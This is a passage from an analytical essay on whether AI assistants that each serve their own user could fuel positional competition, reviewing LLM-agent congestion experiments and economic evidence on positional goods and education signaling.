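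People did much better, averaging about 62 minutes across twelve groups of 20, with or without the warning. Some players usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced out. The agents had almost no such variety. In comparable groups of 20, 98 out of 100 agents that saw the warning took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time. Ezaki and colleagues consider human variety a plausible explanation for the balance but did not isolate its effect.

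Another 24 groups mixed agents and people. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. The people had learned to use the road that the agents avoided, taking it 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. If those agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have been better off choosing for themselves.

The same team found a similar pattern with computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). They told each of 16 agents to complete its own job. One of the two servers could handle six jobs per round, and the other could handle two. The larger one broke down and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, nine agents had one round left, and each received a record showing that a job had just succeeded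 on the larger server.

The record, with a description of how the server might recover, reduced missed deadlines among Claude Haiku 5.5 agents from 30% to 19%. But all nine agents then chose the larger server every time, leaving the smaller one idle, so only six jobs finished when eight could have. Each agent had a 67% chance of success on the larger server, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to the idle one. All five models in the study left some capacity unused after they received the record. The identical agents lacked a way to make different choices. In two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread the requests and increased the number of completed jobs. Agents that all received the same number did not spread out in this way.

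In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each model saw only how many had tried in recent rounds. A varied group that adapted by trial and error overloaded the resource more often than agents that flipped coins when there was room for fewer than about half the models, but did better than those agents when there was room for more than half. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm.

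However, the comparison favored the coin-flipping agents, because Johnson set their chance of trying equal to the share of agents that the resource could hold. With one place for seven agents, each tried one time in seven on average, and arithmetic shows that such a group exceeds capacity in about 26% of rounds. Demand exceeded capacity in 91.5% of rounds in the most sophisticated group, whose agents adapted to their wins and losses and could sense how the others grouped together. The simulation also used the capacity to turn each of these agents' forecasts into a chance of trying, but, unlike with the coin-flipping agents, Johnson did not set their average demand equal to the capacity. Part of the difference may therefore reflect what he built into the simple agents.

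The win rate that Johnson stresses doesn't show that any agent gained at the others' expense. Some individuals in the most sophisticated group won 84.2% of the time while the system was failing, which Johnson presents as private profit amid collective failure. But the scoring gives a point to any agent that holds back in an overloaded round, so one that never tried to use the resource would have won about nine times out of ten.

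In all three studies, agents choose only where to go or whether to go. They can crowd a road or a server, but they can't keep increasing their effort in a contest, which is the behavior the arms-race hypothesis describes. The results are better evidence for a separate danger, that assistants built on the same model will give many people the same advice at the same time.

### The missing experiment

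As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to include many assistants that each maximize a different person's empowerment while those people adapt to one another. Some researchers have proposed or built parts of one. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a world with limited resources and a network of agents that each have their own internal reward. The proposal has no results yet, and it concerns self-organization in artificial networks rather than help for users. *The Energy Society* (2026) has a useful design for comparing objectives. It places five language-model agents in one simulated economy and instructs them to maximize either their own energy or the total energy of all five.

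Yang and colleagues name adaptive bystanders as an important extension of their work. It is hard to guess how adaptation would change the results. On the two roads, people who adapted to the agents did better than they would have under an even split, so a simulation with a fixed bystander may exaggerate the harm. In a contest for a fixed number of posts, adapting might mean working harder, and a simulation with a fixed bystander would then miss most of the harm.

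A direct test could start from the same grid. The experimenter would give the bystander an assistant too, penalize both people for effort, make some goals too scarce for everyone to reach, and let the people and assistants keep learning. The test would need three runs, with no assistants, one assistant and two. If the arms-race hypothesis is right, the first person to get an assistant should gain a lot. Once both have one, both should work harder than they did with none, without being able to reach more goals. If both can reach more goals and the extra effort is small, the hypothesis fails for that world. Repeating the test with more plentiful goals would then show how scarce they must be for a race to begin.

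## Which option-expanding goods are positional, and how strongly?

A certificate that only sorts applicants gives no one an advantage once every applicant has it. Part of the benefit of savings, however, doesn't depend on how much anyone else has. To compare such goods, we need to measure how much of a person's gain remains when everyone else makes the same gain.

### A measure of positionality

Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, model a person's satisfaction with a good as depending partly on the amount she has and partly on how that amount compares with the average. In base-2 logarithms, one version of their formula is

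$$\text{value} = \log_2 x - t\,\log_2 \bar{x}$$

Here x is her own amount, x̄ is the average amount, and t is the degree of positionality, from 0 to 1. In a large population, one person who doubles her amount barely moves the average, so she gains 1. If everyone doubles theirs, the average doubles too, and each person gains only 1 − t.

| Degree of positionality | She alone doubles | Everyone doubles | Everyone but her doubles |
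|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| t = 0.4 | +1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| t = 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Doubling a user's own holding is worth 1 to her whatever t is. An assistant that considers only its own user therefore has no reason to choose a good that takes nothing from others over one that is purely positional.

Whether a race leaves people worse off also depends on how much effort the extra holding takes. Suppose a person values the effort of doubling her holding at 0.8. If only she doubles, she gains 1 and comes out 0.2 ahead. If everyone doubles, each person is still 0.2 ahead when t = 0, but 0.2 behind when t = 0.4 and 0.8 behind when t = 1. In general, when the value of the effort lies between 1 − t and 1, doubling benefits a person who does it alone but leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. A weakly positional good therefore causes a wasteful race only if the effort nearly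 cancels the gain from doubling alone.

The formula measures satisfaction, not empowerment, and doubling a person's money rarely doubles the number of outcomes she can reach. Her feelings about a neighbour's wealth may also not reflect whether it reduces her options. Estimates of t based on people's feelings are therefore only a rough guide to the competition for options.

### Why differences between goods matter

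Frank's arms race needs some goods to be more positional than others, and a small calculation shows how large the resulting loss could be. Suppose every household divides its resources between housing and free time, and adds up the value of the two. A household takes the averages as given, so t plays no part in its decision, and it divides its resources equally. If all households could decide together, they would count only the part of each gain that survives when everyone makes it, and the best share for housing would be

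$$\frac{1-t_H}{(1-t_H)+(1-t_L)}$$

where t_H is the positionality of housing and t_L that of free time. If both are 0.5, the best share is one half, which households choose anyway. If housing has a t of 0.56 and free time a t of 0, the best share is 31%. Households then put far too much into housing, and it would take about 8% more resources to make up for the mistake. If free time has a t of 0.41, the best share rises to 43% and the loss shrinks to about 1%. The damage therefore depends heavily on how positional free time is, which Frank's argument treats as low.

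Income comparisons may also affect how much people work. In a study Frank cites, the economists David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite found that a woman was 16 to 25% more likely to seek paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband. Sisters' households may resemble each other or differ in other ways that affect work, so the finding does not prove that rivalry was the cause.

A race could also crowd out safety. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports a 2005 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway in which health and safety were among the least positional goods. But people can compete over safety without caring about rank. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) describes small-car drivers sharing the road with vehicles two or three times as heavy. Frank estimates that their odds of dying in a collision are roughly five times higher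 when one of these vehicles hits them. A family that buys a heavier car protects itself partly by endangering others, even if it never thinks about how its car compares with theirs.

Some critics think positional spending does more good than Frank allows. Bernardino and Araújo recount the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the few who buy luxuries pay for experiments with goods that many people can later afford. Frank answers that money diverted from luxuries into investment would also produce innovation. Neither argument settles the matter, because it depends on which spending would produce more useful inventions.

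### What people choose in surveys

Alpizar and colleagues estimated t by asking 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose a society for an imagined grandchild. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average person earned 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over seven questions. Prices were the same in both societies. The students had to pick the society where the grandchild would be "most content", without considering which was better overall. A student who switched from B to A when the grandchild's income in B fell to about 245,000 had a t of about 0.5, because at that t the two societies are equally good for the grandchild.

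The researchers asked shorter sets of questions about four goods that the grandchild's employer would provide as a benefit. In one set, the grandchild got either a car worth 4.5 million colones where the average car was worth 5.4 million, or a cheaper car where the average was 3.6 million. The results in the table exclude inconsistent answers.

| Good | Average t | Students with t below 0.25 | Students with t above 0.75 |
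|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 33% | 47% |
| Cars | 0.55 | 32% | 43% |
| Income | 0.45 | 48% | 34% |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 51% | 30% |
| Holidays | 0.41 | 51% | 31% |

On these averages, if everyone's income doubled, each person would gain a little over half the satisfaction they would have gained if only their own income had doubled. Cars and housing come out more positional than holidays and insurance, as Frank's argument requires, but the gap is modest. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that it is wider in real life, because respondents to a questionnaire can see everyone's insurance as easily as everyone's car.

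The students were more divided than the averages suggest. Fewer than a quarter had an income t between 0.125 and 0.9. Another 31% chose society B even in the last question, where the grandchild earned 200,000. That is five sixths of the average, the same ratio as in society A, but a third less money than in A. According to the formula, even someone who cared only about relative income would have no reason to choose B. Some students may have looked at the gap in colones between the grandchild's income and the average, which is smaller in B. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that others followed a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who care, or don't care, about status. When they left out students who always chose the same society, the average t rose to 0.63 for housing and fell to 0.38 for holidays.

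Solnick and Hemenway had asked American students similar questions in 1998, but only one for each good, so their results give the share of students who chose each answer rather than values of t. According to Alpizar and colleagues, 48% preferred a society where their income would be higher relative to others' but lower in absolute terms. Concern for relative standing was strongest for the students' own attractiveness and for praise from a supervisor, and weakest for holidays. Praise is more relevant here than attractiveness because a supervisor's good opinion can lead to a promotion.

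One American holiday question offered a choice between one week off when others had none and two weeks when others had four. Only 20% made the positional choice, the single week. About half of the Costa Rican students made the positional choice in a question that, on one version of the formula, should have divided people at the same value of t. But they had to give up only two days out of twenty, whereas respondents to the American question had to give up half of their holiday. The two groups may also have differed in their attitudes, but if wording explains even part of the difference, the exact values of t deserve little confidence.

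*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* makes this objection more generally, arguing that answers depend on a survey's structure and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices reveal an interest in real rather than relative income. The students had nothing at stake, and a person who would accept a lower income for an imaginary grandchild may not accept a pay cut to live among poorer neighbours. The surveys are better evidence for a ranking of goods than for any particular number, and that ranking is similar in both countries.

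### What people do when others get richer

The Dutch Postcode Lottery is close to an experiment with real money. Each week it draws a postcode, which covers about 19 addresses, and pays every participant there €12,500 per ticket. One participant also wins a BMW. About a third of the Dutch population takes part, so most households in a winning postcode see neighbours become richer while their own income stays the same.

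Six months after each lottery draw, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *Sociale effecten van loterijprijzen*, sent questionnaires to winning postcodes and to nearby postcodes that had not won. Among households that did not play, 23.6% in winning postcodes had bought a car since the draw, against 17.3% in the nearby postcodes. In a further analysis, having a next-door neighbour who won raised the chance of buying a car by 6.75 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

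Chance decided which postcodes won, so the comparison isn't confounded by differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods. But only about a third of the questionnaires came back, and winners and their neighbours may have had different reasons for replying. Kuhn and colleagues also acknowledge that rivalry may not explain the car purchases, since neighbours may have swapped information about new cars or bought the winners' old ones. The neighbours of winners did not report being less happy, which fits these explanations better than the idea that they bought cars to regain lost standing.

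Shemesh, Zapatero and Zenou (2022) studied car purchases in Southern California and found that neighbours influenced each other more in suburbs where people were likely to know one another. Purchases of one make also influenced purchases of other makes, so recommendations of a particular make cannot fully explain the effect, although neighbours might still persuade each other that it is time for a new car.

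Even if rivalry caused the purchases, we could not estimate t from them. In the formula above, a neighbour's new car lowers a person's satisfaction but does not change what she would gain by buying one herself. Other formulas, including some based on the difference between her car and the average car, predict that she would try to catch up. People can therefore suffer from comparisons without changing their behaviour, and a change in behaviour does not show how much they suffered.

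A field experiment with credit cards separates status from usefulness more cleanly. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum card normally required an income of about $35,500 a year, which only a tenth of its active card customers had. They offered 835 customers a paid upgrade, some to the platinum card and others to an ordinary-looking card with all the same benefits. At the same price, 21.0% accepted the platinum card and 13.7% the ordinary-looking one. About a third of the demand for the platinum card therefore came from something other than its benefits.

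The difference of 7.3 points is large for this market. When the bank called back customers who had turned down the plain card and offered them a 25% discount, acceptance rose by only 3.7 points. Platinum customers were also more likely to use the card where others could see it, such as in restaurants and bars. In restaurants, 48% of them gave up discounts or cash back they could have had with another card.

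To test for a positional externality, Bursztyn and colleagues offered existing platinum customers a more expensive "diamond" card with identical functions. Among customers who first learned that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum, 41% accepted, compared with 22% of the others. The lower requirement made the platinum card less exclusive without changing how it worked. This is close to a direct demonstration of the externality, but only 93 customers took part. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could be anything from almost zero to nearly 40 percentage points. The customers were also well-off and already had a premium card, so the result may not apply to other people or to goods that matter more.

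Competition may affect saving as well as spending. In China, where boys came to outnumber girls, the economists Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang argued in 2011 that parents of sons were saving to improve their sons' chances of marriage, and that the pressure spread to other families. They compared savings across regions with different sex ratios and between households with sons and with daughters, and estimated that this motive could account for about half of the rise in the household savings rate between 1990 and 2007. Regions with more surplus men may also differ in pensions, house prices or attitudes to family, which could also affect saving, so the size of the effect is less certain than the mechanism.

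If Wei and Zhang are right, the families' behaviour closely resembles the arms race that selfish assistants might cause. Each family's saving improves its own son's chances of marrying, but saving by all of them does not create more brides. Unlike contestants in the Tullock model, who use up their effort, the families end up with more money.

### Rank, savings and credentials

Rank is the simplest of the three goods to classify because its total is fixed. Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, builds on the economist Ugo Pagano's definition, in which a positive amount of a purely positional good for one person means an equal negative amount for others. His example is the Tuscan town of San Gimignano, where rich families in the Middle Ages built about eighty towers to display their power. Vatiero says that builders left a gap the width of a brick between towers,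 although shared walls would have been cheaper, to keep towers too expensive for poorer families. Any standing a family gained from a tall tower was lost by its neighbours, so the total did not change, but the families still paid for the stone and labour.

An assistant that raises its user's rank always lowers someone else's, even when the ranking is useful. For example, a hospital uses a ranking of skill when it gives its hardest operations to its best surgeons.

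Savings are partly positional. A reserve that covers a broken boiler or three months without work is useful however much the neighbours have saved. But a family can also use the money to bid for things in short supply, where its usefulness depends on the other bidders. Alpizar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the positionality of income is the average positionality of the goods people buy with it, weighted by how they spend an additional unit of income. If the same rule holds for savings, a family that would keep 60% of any extra savings as a reserve (t = 0) and use 40% to bid for a home in fixed supply (t = 1) has savings with a t of 0.4.

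Homes near good schools are a plausible example of a good in fixed supply. Suppose 400 families want the 100 homes near the best school, and every family doubles the amount it can pay. The price doubles, and the same 100 families move in. If builders can add homes, or if other schools improve, more families get what they want and t falls. The extra money goes to whoever sells the homes, so the loss is the free time that families gave up to earn it.

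In his lecture, Frank calls the spread of such spending an "expenditure cascade". When the richest families build larger houses, families just below them adjust their idea of an acceptable house and spend more, and so on down the income scale. With two colleagues, he compared median house prices in 181 American school districts in 2000. They measured inequality by dividing family income at the 95th percentile by median family income. Where this ratio was one unit higher, the median house cost about $38,000 more, in a sample where the average price was just under $125,000. The comparison accounted for median income, the share of retired people and school spending per pupil.

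These figures are consistent with a cascade but do not establish one, because districts with a few very rich families may also have better views, less land to build on or shorter journeys to well-paid jobs. In the same analysis, school spending per pupil had no clear relationship with house prices, so the spending data do not directly support the idea that families were bidding for better schools. But spending is a poor measure of school quality, and Frank suggests that higher taxes in high-spending districts may have held prices down.

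Whether competition raises or lowers savings depends on what people compete for. Frank argues that American families save less because they have to keep up with what others spend now. In China, Wei and Zhang argue, families save more because they will have to compete later, when a son looks for a wife. An assistant that plans far ahead might act more like the Chinese parents, because money in the bank leaves its user more options than money already spent on a house. The user would be better protected against bad luck even if everyone else saved more too.

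Credentials combine skill and rank, as the hospital certificate did. The part of a course's value that comes from useful skill has a t near 0, and the part that only moves its holder up a list of applicants has a t near 1. A course's t is about 0.3 if skill provides 70% of its value to the holder, and about 0.7 if skill provides 30%. Economists have long disputed how much of education's payoff comes from skill. Skill can also become partly positional when the jobs that use it are limited. Only ten of the forty applicants for ten posts could be hired, even if their certificate had taught them something.

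### Competing on more ladders

According to Bernardino and Araújo, the economists Kashdan and Klein criticized Frank in 2006 for overlooking voluntary solutions. One such solution might be for people to compete in more areas. Four colleagues can't all be the best paid, but one can be the best cook in the group, another the best runner, and so on. If each cares most about the area in which she ranks highest, all four can be satisfied with their position.

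There is some evidence that pride from one source can replace status from another. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 405 people online to write about either an event that had made them proud or their media habits. Those who wrote about a proud moment were less keen on gift certificates for luxury clothing brands. Their earlier trial with the platinum card was too small for a precise estimate. The effect of a short writing task may also wear off before people next go shopping.

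Adding more status ladders helps less when the prize is a real option, such as a job. An applicant who wins medals for running still needs a post, and her medals don't create an eleventh one at the hospital. Splitting up a contest can still reduce the effort people put into it, even if the total value of the prizes stays the same. In the Tullock contest described earlier, ten people competing for a prize of 100 each spend 9 and expect a net gain of 1. If the organizers split it into five two-person contests, each with a prize of 20, the same formula has each person spend 5 for a half chance of winning 20, for an expected net gain of 5. Total spending falls from 90 to 50.

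This works only if people stay in their own contests. If all ten enter all five, each spends 1.8 on each contest, which again adds up to 9, and the saving disappears. An assistant trying to keep its user's options open would have a reason to enter her in every contest worth the effort. Assistants built on the same model might also all recommend the same contest, much as the simulated commuters in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment crowded onto one road.

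## Does education pay by building skill or by signaling it?

People with more schooling generally earn more, and economists have two main explanations. In human capital theory, which Gary Becker set out in the 1960s, schools teach skills that employers value. In signaling theory, employers pay educated people more because schooling reveals abilities they already had. Another year of study can raise a user's pay under either theory, but if every assistant recommends it, total output rises only to the extent that the extra year builds skill.

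### Spence's model

The best-known signaling model is in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In it, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is, and may not find out until long after hiring her. But the employer can see her schooling, and bases her pay on how productive earlier employees with the same schooling turned out to be.

Suppose half of all workers produce 1 and the other half, the able ones, produce 2. Schooling teaches them nothing useful. An amount of schooling y costs a less able worker y and an able worker only y/2, where the cost includes time and effort as well as money. Employers believe that anyone with at least y* of schooling produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and they pay accordingly. Nobody gains by stopping partway to y* or going beyond it, so each worker gets either none or exactly y*. The less able do without schooling, and the able get it,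 if

$$1 > 2 - y^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - \tfrac{y^*}{2} > 1$$

Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2. Employers then find that their belief was correct and have no reason to change it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two groups reveal which is which by making different choices. Without signals, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. The table compares the outcomes for 100 workers.

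| | Total output | Total cost of schooling | Able worker's pay minus schooling | Less able worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signaling | 150 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Required level of 1.2 | 150 | 30 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Required level of 1.8 | 150 | 45 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Signaling leaves even the able workers worse off. It raises their pay by 0.5, but they spend more than 0.5 on schooling. None of them gains by refusing to study, because a worker without schooling is paid 1.

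Able workers can gain from signaling if they are a minority. If only 20 of the 100 workers are able, everyone earns 1.2 without signals. With a required schooling level of 1.2, each able worker ends up with 1.4 and everyone else with 1. The able workers gain 4 in total and the others lose 16, and the difference of 12 is the cost of the schooling.

The required level of education has nothing to do with the job. Spence points out that raising it uses up more resources without improving the sorting. He also shows that men and women with identical abilities could face different requirements, such as 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, even if employers are not prejudiced. Able women would then spend 0.95 on schooling and able men 0.55.

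A schooling requirement can survive even when it tells employers nothing about who is more able. Suppose employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 of schooling is less able, and pay them 1. They assume that people with at least 0.4 have the same mix of ability as the whole population, and pay them 1.5. Less able workers then get the schooling too, because 1.5 minus the 0.4 it costs them is more than 1, so everyone meets the requirement.

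### Cheaper schooling in the same model

Spence wrote long before AI assistants, so what follows is an inference from his model and not something anyone has observed. His equations also cover other costs. If schooling costs a less able worker a₁ per unit and an able worker a₂, the required level separates them when

$$\frac{1}{a_1} < y^* < \frac{1}{a_2}$$

In the original example, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is one half. If help from an assistant halves both costs, the range moves from between 1 and 2 to between 2 and 4. A requirement of 1.5 no longer works, because a less able worker can now meet it for 0.75 and gain 1 in pay. Employers would find that some of their educated recruits were less able, and would have to require more education. If they doubled the requirement to 3, an able worker would spend 0.75 on schooling, as she did before. This matches the Tullock contest, where lowering the cost of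 effort also left spending unchanged. But the model does not determine which requirement in the new range employers would choose, so able workers could spend somewhat more or less.

Cheaper schooling can also create a signal where none existed. Spence considers a case where schooling comes only in amounts of one or three units. At the original costs, one unit doesn't separate able workers from less able ones, and three units cost an able worker 1.5, which is more than the extra pay. At half the cost, three units cost an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5, so only able workers gain by getting them.

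Help might benefit less able students more than others. *The More Abstract the Better*, a paper about changes in the cost of education, suggests that online education may do this. Suppose it brings the cost per unit of education to 0.6 for less able students and 0.4 for able ones. Meeting the lowest requirement that separates the groups then costs an able worker about 0.67, compared with 0.5 in the original example. As the two groups' costs per unit converge, the cost of meeting that requirement approaches 1, the whole difference in pay. Once they are equal, no requirement can separate the groups, so education no longer signals ability.

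Workers can gain when a signal fails in this model. If employers drop the requirement, all workers earn 1.5 and spend nothing on schooling, which is better for everyone than the original equilibrium. But employers may keep the requirement after it has become uninformative, and everyone would then pay to meet it. When able workers are a minority, they can also lose if the signal fails, because it had raised their pay.

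If only some students could afford a good AI assistant, a degree would partly show who had one. Streb (2006) notes that the cost of education depends partly on things like parents' income, which firms regard as noise if it doesn't affect productivity.

### Private returns, social returns and matching

The private return to education is what it yields to the person who gets it, and the social return is what it yields to the whole population. In Spence's example with an education requirement of 1.5, an able worker spends 0.75 and gains 1 in pay, so her private return is positive. The social return is negative because the population spends the same 0.75 and produces no more than before. If the schooling had raised her output from 1 to 2 and her employer paid her for the increase, the two returns would be equal. The economist David Autor uses Spence's paper in his lecture notes to show that a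 free market can produce too much information, because people profit from disclosing facts whose social value is lower than the cost of conveying them.

Information about workers has social value if it puts people in jobs that suit them. Spence accepts this objection to the claim that signaling has no social return. Suppose there is also a demanding job in which an able worker produces 4, while a less able worker makes mistakes so costly that output is −2. Without signals, workers would produce an average of 1 in this job, so employers do better to keep everyone in ordinary jobs, where 100 workers produce 150. With signals, the 50 able workers move to the demanding job and total output rises to 250.

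For the signal to work at these rates of pay, the requirement must lie between 3 and 6. A requirement of 3.5 costs the able workers 87.5 in total, which is less than the additional output of 100, so the population gains overall. A requirement of 5 costs them 125, which is more than the additional output. Better matching can therefore justify some signaling, but it gives employers no reason to require more than sorting needs. Spence adds that we can judge the system only against realistic alternatives, which might include a test or a trial period.

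### Caplan's argument that most of it is signaling

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in his 2018 book *The Case Against Education* that most of education's payoff comes from signaling. He says that students spend years on subjects few of them use at work and forget much of what they learn, yet employers still pay more to people with degrees. If he is right, society would be richer with less time spent in school.

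Caplan also relies on the "sheepskin effect", a jump in pay when someone finishes a degree. In a post on Econlib, he acknowledges that finishing might add skill if an incomplete programme is of little use, like a car missing a tire. But he says most researchers attribute the jump to signaling, because students are unlikely to learn so much more in the last year than in earlier years.

Each part of this case has a good reply. Students may forget facts but keep a general ability to reason. Graduates may differ from dropouts in ways that employers can see for themselves, in which case they would have earned more even without the certificate. Critics also ask why employers don't save money by testing school leavers instead of waiting for them to graduate. Caplan answers that a degree also shows persistence and a willingness to follow rules, which a short test cannot measure.

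Average pay at each level of education can't show whether schooling builds skill or signals it. Under both theories, as the economist Carolina Arteaga explains in an article for ProMarket, abler people get more schooling and earn more. Researchers therefore look for equally skilled people with different credentials, or equally able people who were taught different things.

### Credentials without extra learning

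In Florida and Texas, students had to stay until the end of twelfth grade, earn enough course credits and pass exit exams to get a high school diploma, according to Damon Clark's summary for the University of Bristol. Students just above and just below the pass mark have almost the same skills, but only those above it get the diploma. If employers treat the diploma as a signal, students who narrowly pass should earn more than those who narrowly fail.

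*The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compared students in Texas and Florida who narrowly passed or narrowly failed the exit exams required for a diploma, and found little evidence that the diploma itself raised earnings. An earlier version (Martorell and Clark, 2010) ruled out an effect larger than 8% of earnings in either state, and larger than 5 or 6% with the states combined, though a smaller effect could still be worth having. Both groups had stayed to the end of school, so the comparison tests the value of the certificate, not what employers infer from twelve years of attendance.

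Results for another certificate, the GED (General Educational Development) high school equivalency credential, were more favourable to signaling. States set different pass marks, so a score that earned the credential in one state could fail in another. Tyler, Murnane and Willett, in *Estimating the Impact of the GED on the Earnings of Young Dropouts*, used these differences to compare people with similar scores. Among young white dropouts on the margin of passing, the credential raised earnings by 10 to 19%. Brown University (2000) reported that the study covered 80,000 people and measured the gain five years after the test. Few of these low scorers continued their education, so the gain probably reflects the signal rather than later study. For nonwhite dropouts, the researchers found no statistically significant gain.

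Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, found no gain in a similar comparison in Texas, which raised its pass mark in 1997. They compared dropouts who had passed under the old standard with dropouts who later got the same scores and failed. They suspect the credential was worth little because Texas had kept its pass mark low for so long. This fits Spence's model, in which a credential's value depends on who else can get it.

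The exit-exam and GED results may also differ because they cover different people. A student who narrowly fails an exit exam has still completed twelfth grade, which an employer can check. A dropout without a GED may have little to set her apart from much weaker applicants. Both sets of estimates measure how much one certificate adds to its holder's pay, not how much of education's total payoff comes from signaling.

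### Less teaching for the same degree

In 2006, Universidad de los Andes, Colombia's top university, shortened its economics and business degrees from four and a half years to four. Economics lost 20% of its credits and business 14%. The university gave its limited places to the applicants with the best exam scores, so the shorter course did not let in weaker students. The number of entrants, their average scores and the graduation rate did not change noticeably. If a degree from Los Andes only showed that its holder was good enough to get in and finish, graduates' pay should have stayed the same.

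*The effect of human capital on earnings* (Arteaga, 2018) estimates from administrative records that pay fell by about 16% for economics graduates and 13% for business graduates after their university cut its courses. An earlier version (Arteaga, 2016) compared them with graduates in the same subjects from other top-ten universities that had not cut their courses. Students who had enrolled before the cut but studied under the new curriculum also earned less, so a change in who applied is unlikely to explain the result.

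Many leading employers knew about the reform. They told Arteaga that they had seen the difference in their recruitment tests and that some of the newly optional material, including monetary policy, public finance and trade, was vital for their jobs. An economics graduate's chance of being hired by Colombia's central bank fell by 17 percentage points.

The study is strong evidence against pure signaling, but the fall in pay probably overstates how much output Colombia lost. A 16% drop is very large for half a year of study, since Arteaga cites worldwide estimates of 2 to 20% for the return to a full year. Part of the drop seems to have come from graduates working at lower-paying firms. If the central bank hired someone from another university instead, that person gained much of what the Los Andes graduate lost. The missing courses taught real skill, but part of its value to these graduates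 was positional.

A school reform in China in 1980 added a year to primary school. The economists Alex Eble and Feng Hu found that this raised wages by only about 2%, and concluded that signaling plays an important role in the return to primary education. But Arteaga points out that the extra year contained no extra coursework, so human capital theory would also predict a small gain.

A Norwegian reform that made boys stay in school longer also raised their scores on the IQ test that the army gave them at about 18. An additional year of schooling added about a quarter of a standard deviation. Judging by how pay varies with these scores, that increase would be worth about 3.2% in earnings. The figure is rough, because IQ and pay may be linked for other reasons, but it supports the reply that schooling can build general ability even if students forget the details.

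### How much of the return is signaling?

*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) uses the same Norwegian reform to estimate how much of the return to education comes from signaling. The reform raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities introduced it at different times between 1960 and 1975. The study follows the earnings of 718,237 men born between 1950 and 1980.

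Aryal and colleagues' method depends on what employers know. Suppose the law makes a boy stay in school a year longer than he would have chosen. An employer who doesn't know this takes the extra year as a sign of ability and pays him for that as well as for what he learned, so his pay reflects the private return. An employer who knows about the law pays only for what he learned, so his pay reflects the social return. The researchers assume that employers knew when the largest municipality in their area introduced the reform, but not when the smaller ones did.

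Employers also learn from watching people work. A man whose extra year wrongly suggested high ability should gradually lose that part of his pay. If the value of skill stays constant over a career, the pay gain from an additional year of schooling after t years of work is

$$r_t = r_\infty + \theta_t\,(r_0 - r_\infty), \qquad \theta_t = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+(t-1)\kappa}$$

Here r₀ is the gain at the start of a worker's career, and r∞ is the gain that remains once employers know exactly how productive he is. The weight θ is how much employers still rely on schooling to judge ability, and κ is how fast they learn. For men from the smaller municipalities, the estimates are 19.2% for r₀, 5.0% for r∞ and 0.532 for κ. The formula then gives the following values.

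| Years of work | Weight on schooling | Pay gain from an additional year of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 19.2% |
| 1 | 47% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 15% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 6% | 5.8% |

Signaling therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain from education at the start of a career, but after fifteen years almost all of it comes from skill. Someone who looked only at the competition for first jobs could reasonably conclude that Caplan is right, but they would find little sign of signaling among forty-year-olds.

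Aryal and colleagues compare the returns over a whole career by treating an extra year of schooling as an investment that costs a year's earnings. In their main estimate, which allows the value of skill to change with experience, the private return is 7.9% a year and the social return is 5.4%. Signaling accounts for the difference, about 32% of the private return. In other versions of the calculation, its share is between 28% and 34%.

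The estimate is less certain than this narrow range implies. Among men from the largest municipalities, where pay should reflect skill alone, an additional year of schooling raised earnings by 8.8% on average. That is higher than the long-run figure for men from smaller municipalities, and Aryal and colleagues allow for a real difference in what schooling was worth to the two groups. The signaling estimate therefore depends mainly on how the gain faded among men from smaller municipalities, and it would be wrong if the gain faded for reasons other than employers learning how skilled the men were. The calculation also leaves out any output gained by matching people to better jobs, which would raise the social return. It covers men with relatively little schooling, and the signaling share may be different for a university degree.

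A more recent study, *Unbundling Returns to Postsecondary Degrees and Skills* (2024), looks at college graduates in Colombia. One standard deviation more of a measured skill, such as numeracy or a foreign language, predicted only 1 to 3% higher earnings, and graduates of more reputable schools earned more. That could indicate signaling, but the study interprets degrees and test scores as measures of different kinds of skill and does not separate skill building from signaling.

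These studies leave a wide range for signaling's share of education's payoff. The exit-exam results are consistent with one certificate having no signaling value, and the Colombian reform shows that signaling cannot explain all of a degree's payoff. Only the Norwegian study estimates the share directly, at about a third over a career. Caplan's claim that the share exceeds one half looks unlikely to hold for the schooling that the Norwegian reform added, but the evidence does not rule it out for university degrees.

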